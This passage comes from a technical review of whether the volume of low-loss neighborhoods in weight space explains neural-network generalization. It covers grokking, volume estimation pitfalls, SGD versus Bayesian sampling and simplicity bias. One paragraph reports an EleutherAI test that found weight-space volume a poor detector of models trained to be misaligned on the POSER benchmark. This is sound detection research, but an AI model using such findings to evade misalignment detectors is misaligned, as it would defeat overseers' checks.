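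Work based on the learning coefficient, the exponent λ in V ≈ C · c^λ for small loss thresholds c, suggests the opposite. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and found a higher coefficient for memorizing solutions than for generalizing ones. In their theory, grokking moves the network from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one, which the Bayesian posterior prefers once there is enough data.

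For modular addition with prime p and K hidden units, their formula for a generic solution is λ = K(3p − 1)/2, as long as K isn't too large. With p = 97 and K = 100, λ is 14,500, just below 14,550, which is half the number of weights. A solution that needs only 40 distinct units can have a λ of 5,800, because the other units leave many directions free.

A lower coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the threshold falls, but the volume may not be larger at every threshold. Suppose that at threshold c, a memorizing basin has volume c^1000 and a generalizing one has volume 10^(−300) · c^900. At c = 0.01, the memorizing basin is larger by 100 orders of magnitude. At c = 0.0001, the generalizing one is larger by the same factor. The two results can therefore both be right if they describe different thresholds.

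The random-direction estimate could also miss an increase in volume. For example, a network with 1,000 weights might have curvatures that are all 1 while it memorizes. After it generalizes, 400 of them are 10 and 600 are one millionth. By the ellipsoid formula, the volume has grown by 1,600 orders of magnitude. But the average curvature has risen from 1 to 4, so an estimate from a typical direction falls by about 300 orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown that this happens in grokking, but one would expect this kind of change if a network stops using many of its units.

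Bae and Jeong's sequential Monte Carlo method would be one way to check this, though they did not study grokking (Opus and Lu, 2026, *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*).

Zhang and colleagues' account of grokking as the relaxation of a glass concerns total volume, not the size of single neighborhoods. Generalizing networks could have a larger total volume than memorizing ones even if each has a smaller neighborhood. For example, 10^500 generalizing neighborhoods of volume 10^(−1200) would fill more space than 10^100 memorizing neighborhoods of volume 10^(−1000).

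### Language models and unusual behavior

Only a few of these measurements involve language models. The volume around Pythia 31M fell during training, but this is weak evidence about generalization because there was no memorizing version of the model for comparison.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) moved language models' parameters in random directions and tested the models' abilities along the way. Performance stayed nearly constant up to some distance, then collapsed. This collapse appeared mainly on benchmarks where the model had to generate an answer. Performance changed smoothly on benchmarks that used the probabilities the model assigned to given answers.

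A sharp edge makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary, but the volume still depends heavily on that choice. If a model with half a billion weights lost its abilities over the last 5% of the distance, placing the edge at the end of that drop instead of the start would increase the volume by more than ten million orders of magnitude.

EleutherAI tested whether local volume could detect models trained to be misaligned, because a model whose behavior depends on complicated strategic reasoning might be more sensitive to changes in its weights. The test used POSER, a benchmark that includes aligned models and models trained to pursue goals such as maximizing some quantity. An existing method adds random noise to a model's activations, the values it computes as it processes text. With strong noise, the misaligned models changed their behavior more than the aligned ones.

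Adding noise to the weights did not have the same effect. The misaligned models changed slightly less on average than the aligned ones, and volume was a mediocre detector however the researchers used it. Restricting the weight changes to layer 15, where the other method adds its noise, made no important difference.

In anomaly detection, the score of 0.38 means that normal inputs tended to have smaller volumes than anomalous ones. Reversing the rule would give 0.62, well below the activation-based method's 0.76. EleutherAI also tried fixing a set of random directions and looking for inputs with unusual patterns of distances along them. This scored 0.572, only slightly better than guessing. The 0.38 is an average over eight datasets, while the 0.76 and 0.572 are averages over ten, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large.

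EleutherAI tested untrained networks, which avoids the effects of training, and found that volume did not fall with larger weights or more layers. The researchers used 100 seeds for each setup and were trying to reproduce findings from *Neural Redshift*, which measures the complexity of random networks in other ways. They concluded that no single number is likely to capture an architecture's inductive bias, its preference for some functions over others. The depth comparison is hard to interpret because adding layers also changes the number of weights, but this doesn't explain the result for larger weights.

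All of these results are estimates from random directions. The misalignment test used only 25 directions per model, so it is mainly evidence that average sensitivity to weight changes is a poor detector of misalignment. The true volumes could still differ.

### Why smaller can mean better or worse

Whether the network with the smaller neighborhood generalizes better depends on how the two networks came to differ.

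| What differs | Smaller neighborhood | Does it generalize better? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra examples with wrong labels | Network that fits them | No |
| Extra examples with correct labels | Network that fits them | Yes |
| Batch size | Large batches | No |
| SAM or AdamW | AdamW | No |
| Training time on modular arithmetic | Later in training | Yes |

Poisoned networks and networks trained on more data both fit examples that the volume measurement leaves out. Only some of the networks that fit the original training set also fit these extra examples, so the total volume must shrink whether the new labels are right or wrong. It shrinks more when the labels are more surprising. Suppose a typical fitting network gets 95% of new examples right, and its errors are independent. Requiring 100 further correct answers multiplies the total volume by 0.95^100, a loss of about two orders of magnitude,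 while requiring 100 wrong answers multiplies it by 0.05^100, a loss of 130 orders of magnitude.

This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that mislabeled images reduce the volume more than correctly labeled ones. On this view, a smaller volume reflects information, right or wrong, that the network has learned beyond the data used for the measurement. Poisoning and larger datasets both shrink the volume, but poisoning worsens generalization by adding wrong information, while larger datasets improve it by adding correct information.

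However, the calculation applies to the total volume and does not require each network's neighborhood to shrink. In a linear model with squared loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so all exact solutions have neighborhoods of the same size, no matter how many further examples they fit. In a neural network, extra examples can push the weights toward places where the outputs are more sensitive. Huang and colleagues' margins suggest that this happens because a network trained on 60 images can keep its boundaries far from all of them, while one trained on 60,000 has to put its boundaries where the classes really meet, which may be close to some of the original 60 images.

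Selection could also explain part of the difference. If training tends to find wide neighborhoods in its loss landscape, a network chosen to meet any additional requirement will usually have a narrower one there. The comparison then shows that training favors width but doesn't directly test whether width improves generalization. Comparing batch sizes or optimizers on the same data is a better test, and there the network that generalizes better usually has the larger neighborhood.

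Training length and weight size can still affect the comparison. The ConvNeXt results would have been the opposite if Scherlis and Belrose had stopped training before step 30,000. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a theory of grokking by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, in which a network performs well on test data only when the overall size of its weights is within a certain range. The filter-normalized and Gaussian measures of volume during grokking both depend on weight size. If the weights grow during training, both measures can fall even when the absolute distances to the neighborhood's edge stay the same. If the weights shrink, as they often do with weight decay, the measured fall would instead understate how much the neighborhood has narrowed.

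## Checking whether two volumes can be compared, and what follows

Most people who estimate volumes want to know which of two networks has the larger neighborhood. Lower bounds on the two volumes can't answer this question. For example, in 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has 10^301 times the volume of the unit ball, and an ellipsoid with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10 has 10^500 times that volume. An estimate from any single direction is exact for the ball, because its radius is 2 everywhere. A typical direction gives only 10^148 for the ellipsoid, because random directions almost never point where it is longest. The estimates therefore make the ball look 153 orders of magnitude larger than the ellipsoid, although it is 199 orders of magnitude smaller.

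Both estimates are valid lower bounds. To conclude that one region is larger, we need a lower bound on its volume that exceeds an upper bound on the other's.

Taking more samples doesn't reveal the mistake. The ellipsoid's samples have a standard deviation of about 9.5 orders of magnitude, so the measured gap is about 16 standard deviations. Sampling 3,000 directions raises the estimate only to 10^181. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* correctly argues that numerical problems don't matter if the differences between volumes are larger than the errors, but the relevant error is the distance from the true volume, which the scatter between samples doesn't measure.

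For an ellipsoid, a typical direction underestimates the log-volume by

(n/2) · log(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the curvatures and G is their geometric mean. In the example, A is 0.505 and G is 0.1, which gives the missing 352 orders of magnitude. The error cancels between two networks only if A/G is the same for both. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, a 19% difference in A/G is enough to hide a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude. Checking this ratio is difficult, because G depends on the smallest curvatures.

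### Eight checks

The following checks can't turn a lower bound into an exact volume, but they catch many comparisons that would fail for other reasons.

1. Use the same region definition for both networks, with the same cost, examples and threshold. A warning sign is an anchor whose own loss is close to the threshold. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, only two networks trained on 60,000 SVHN images reached a low enough loss in the time allowed, and the measured volumes were small and highly variable.
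2. Use the same measure, including the same Gaussian width, and the same number of directions. If ordinary volume and the initialization measure rank the networks differently, the ranking depends on the choice of measure.
3. Compare networks with the same architecture. If they have different numbers of weights, changing the units of the weights can reverse the ranking. Two of the MNIST networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* have 235,146 and 300,938 weights. Expressing every weight in units a tenth as large multiplies the ratio of their volumes by 10^65,792.
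4. Report the size of the weights. If the sums of the squared weights differ by Δ, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ gives the two anchors densities that differ by about Δ/(4.6σ²) orders of magnitude. If this accounts for most of the gap, the comparison mainly reflects how much the weights grew.
5. Measure rescaled copies of each network. The comparison fails if a copy with identical outputs differs from the original by as much as the two networks differ from each other.
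6. Try several preconditioners, and tune them equally hard for both networks. The ranking is unreliable if it changes with the preconditioner, or if removing the largest sample reverses it.
7. Train several networks of each kind from different seeds. If networks of the same kind differ as much as the two kinds do, the gap could be chance. With one network of each kind, we can't tell.
8. Repeat the measurement at several thresholds. If the ranking changes, neither network has the larger neighborhood in general, and the result holds only for a range of thresholds.

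For ordinary volume, the fifth check also tests the estimator, because we know exactly how much rescaling should change the volume. Suppose a neighborhood is a ball in 1,000 dimensions, with 900 incoming and 100 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies its volume by 2^800, or about 10^241. But an estimate from a typical random direction increases by a factor of only about 10^102. The test requires only a ReLU layer and a finite volume, and few other tests on a real network have a known answer.

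The eighth check is weaker than it looks because estimates from random directions tend to grow as c^(n/2) with the threshold c, even when the true volume grows more slowly. The ratio of two networks' estimated volumes then stays the same at every threshold, whether or not their true volumes cross.

### Splitting the probability into volume and density

Even a correct ranking of volumes doesn't tell us which networks training will find. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two questions with an identity. Let A and B be two regions of low training loss, for example one where networks generalize well and one where they generalize badly. Let μ₀ be the initialization measure and P the probability that training ends in a region. Then

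log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [f(A)/f(B)],

where f(A) = P(A)/μ₀(A) is the factor by which training has raised the average probability density in A. The first term on the right is the volume ratio and the second is the density ratio. Before training, f is 1 everywhere and the density term is zero.

The identity is always true, so the volume hypothesis must be a claim about the size of the terms. The strong version implies that the density term is zero at the end of training if A and B have the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a weaker version, in which the volume term is still larger than the density term for suitable choices of A and B. Both regions need a low training loss, because training moves the network out of high-loss regions whatever their volume.

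For example, suppose A has an initialization measure of 10^(−1000) and B has one of 10^(−1200), and training ends in A nine times as often as in B. In base-10 logarithms, the left side is about 1 and the volume term is 200, so the density term must be about −199. Training favors A, which has the larger volume, but much less than it would if it sampled in proportion to volume.

More generally, if a million training runs produce both kinds of network, their frequencies differ by at most about six orders of magnitude. If their estimated volumes differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, then either the density term cancels nearly all of that difference or the volume estimates are wrong.

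### Gradient descent in a quadratic valley

Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to show that gradient descent doesn't sample in proportion to volume within a single basin. Under gradient flow, the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ is multiplied by exp(−λt) after time t. If the starting weights have variance 1, their variance in that direction is then exp(−2λt). The distribution of networks therefore contracts much faster along steep directions than along flat ones.

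In an example with two weights, whose curvatures are 1 and 0.1, the points (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.95) both have a loss of about 0.045. Under the strong hypothesis, the first point should always be about 1.5 times as likely as the second, because it is closer to the center of the starting distribution. But at t = 2 the second point has about six times the density of the first, and at t = 3 it has about 34 million times the density.

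Adding noise can correct this. If the noise has strength D in a direction with curvature λ, the variance there settles at D/λ. With equal noise in all directions, the variances in the example settle at D and 10D, and the density depends only on the loss. In real training, however, the noise is stronger in directions with higher curvature. If it were exactly proportional to the curvature, the cloud would become round whatever the valley's shape.

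This counts against the strong hypothesis, but the example has only one basin, so it doesn't show how training ends up in one basin rather than another. That depends on the sizes of their basins of attraction, which need not match the relative sizes of their low-loss neighborhoods. For example, making the double-well loss steeper narrows the low-loss interval around each minimum without changing its basin of attraction.

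Some theoretical work still treats SGD as approximately Bayesian. Cullen and colleagues model it as sampling from a tempered posterior, which gives the loss more or less weight than an ordinary Bayesian posterior. They assume small steps, batches much smaller than the training set, and gradient noise that changes slowly with the weights. Slowly changing noise alone isn't enough, because noise can stay constant as the weights change and still be stronger in one direction than another.

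Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. They derive a local steady state that is effectively a tempered posterior adjusted for accessibility, and report supporting experiments. A local steady state doesn't by itself determine how often training reaches each basin.

### How closely SGD matches Bayesian sampling

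The most direct evidence compares the functions that networks learn, without measuring any single basin. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a million networks on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained until it classified every training image correctly. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both classified a set of 100 test images identically.

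There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers. For comparison, the researchers drew a million functions from a Bayesian posterior, which gives each function a probability according to how often random weights produce it. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and their two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers found similar agreement with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

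The match was much worse when 20% of the training labels were randomized. The table compares the two experiments. The second experiment used only 50 test images.

| | Correct labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian probability on functions that both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Training's probability on those functions | 97.70% | 24.3% |
| Average test error, Bayesian sampling | 1.61% | 5.80% |
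| Average test error, training | 1.88% | 13.4% |

With random labels, about three quarters of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample, and they made more than twice as many test errors. Here, sampling by volume would have generalized better than training did.

Mingard and colleagues explain both results heuristically. If the volumes of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, other influences on training are unlikely to reverse the order, so functions with large volumes should usually have large basins of attraction. Random labels make the volumes less unequal, so other influences can affect the outcome more. The researchers compare this to evolution, where a search tends to reach common structures first because there are more of them. The argument suits networks that stop training early, because it doesn't require the search to reach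 a steady state.

The evidence depends on several assumptions. The Bayesian probabilities come from a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Pakman and colleagues object that such approximations don't directly apply to practical networks. The experiments that used the standard classification loss needed a further approximation. All the tasks had two classes and at most 100 test inputs. Doubling the test set would roughly square the number of samples needed.

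The researchers could also compare only functions common enough to appear in their samples. They conjecture that training avoids functions that generalize badly as strongly as the Bayesian posterior does, but these functions, including those computed by poisoned networks, are too rare for them to have counted.

Even so, this is good evidence that volume matters when the labels are clean and there is plenty of training data. Peleg and Hein found that SGD clearly beat random sampling, but on tasks with at most 32 training images, so the two results fit the trend of the gap narrowing as data increase. However, the Bayesian probability of a function adds up all the parameter settings that produce it, so the match supports the hypothesis about total volume but doesn't show that the neighborhood of one trained network predicts anything.

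Mingard and colleagues also distinguish why networks generalize at all from how to make them generalize better. Volume may explain the first but leave much of the second unexplained. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the trained networks still broadly followed the Bayesian probabilities.

### When many small minima outweigh a large one

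*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that many small minima could explain why training sometimes found a smaller neighborhood than expected. If the minima in one class are each 1,000 orders of magnitude smaller than those in another, the first class needs more than 10^1000 times as many minima to fill more space.

Such numbers are possible in principle. Every independent two-way choice in how a network solves its task doubles the number of minima, so about 3,300 choices would be enough. But repeated training can't confirm them. Fifty runs give 1,225 pairs of networks, so if no two runs end at the same minimum, we learn only that there are probably hundreds of minima or more. Testing the explanation would require measuring the total volume of each class, for example with the Wang–Landau algorithm.

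The same argument works against the volume hypothesis when bad solutions outnumber good ones. Of the 2^100 possible sets of answers in the MNIST experiment, over half have between 47 and 53 errors, while only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer. For good functions to dominate, a function with few errors therefore needs vastly more volume than a typical bad one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the Bayesian posterior favors good functions strongly enough to outweigh their small number.

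For larger test sets, bad sets of answers can outnumber good ones by a factor comparable to the measured volume gaps. Ten thousand test images in ten classes allow 10^10,000 possible sets of answers, and those with about 90% errors outnumber those with at most 3% by more than 10^9,000 to one. If most of the bad sets had minima of their own, they could cancel nearly all of a volume advantage of 10,000 orders of magnitude for each good minimum. Nobody knows how many of these bad sets a given network can produce while still fitting its training data, so a large volume gap between a few good and poisoned networks can't establish which kind fills more space in total.

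### Whether volume is an explanation

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume is a consequence of simplicity bias and that an explanation can't start from it. Suppose we keep a network and its training data but replace the correct answers on all unseen images with coin flips. The volume of every function stays the same, but the functions that used to generalize now get only about half the answers right. Volume therefore can't explain generalization without some assumption about the task.

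Simplicity bias is more specific because it predicts which functions have large volumes. Mingard and colleagues describe a bound from information theory, under which the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) measures the complexity of f, and a and b don't depend on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability. The bound doesn't guarantee a bias, since a map that gives every function the same probability also satisfies it. In deep tanh networks with large enough starting weights, the bias begins to disappear. Pakman and colleagues cite later experiments in which weakening the bias in this way also made generalization worse, which is better evidence than a correlation.

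But simplicity bias also needs an assumption about the task, because it helps only if the correct function is simple, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge. It describes networks with random weights, so applying it to trained networks requires a further argument. Scherlis and Belrose largely agree about the order of explanation, since they hold that the architecture makes simple functions abundant and the optimizer only has to sample fairly from the low-loss solutions. Whether training does sample fairly is an open empirical question, whichever idea one starts from.

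*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* raises a different objection, to the picture of a broad basin itself. It argues that the useful information in the Hessian is the matrix of how each output responds to each weight, and that researchers should study that matrix directly. For a linear model with squared loss, the matrix is just the inputs, so the curvature can't distinguish a good solution from a bad one.

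A reply to the post based on singular learning theory says that the intuition about broad basins is broadly correct but needs heavy caveats. In singular models, which include neural networks, the low-loss region can look very different from a smooth bowl.

The reply also points out a trade-off between the learning coefficient λ and the loss. With m training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the region with the smaller value of approximately

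mL + λ log m,

where L is the region's lowest average loss. Suppose one region has L = 0.02 and λ = 100, and another has L = 0.01 and λ = 200. The learner prefers the first region up to about 117,000 examples and the second beyond that. Neither region is the better choice at every amount of data, even though their shapes never change.

This theory also suggests a natural loss threshold for comparing volumes: about λ/m above the minimum, which is the typical loss of a Bayesian learner. This threshold falls as the training set grows. According to the reply, the theory's predictions hold at about 200 examples, but this can't be true for every network. With λ = 14,500, as in the modular-addition example based on Cullen and colleagues' formula, 200 examples would put the typical loss more than 70 above the minimum, far outside the region where the approximation makes sense.
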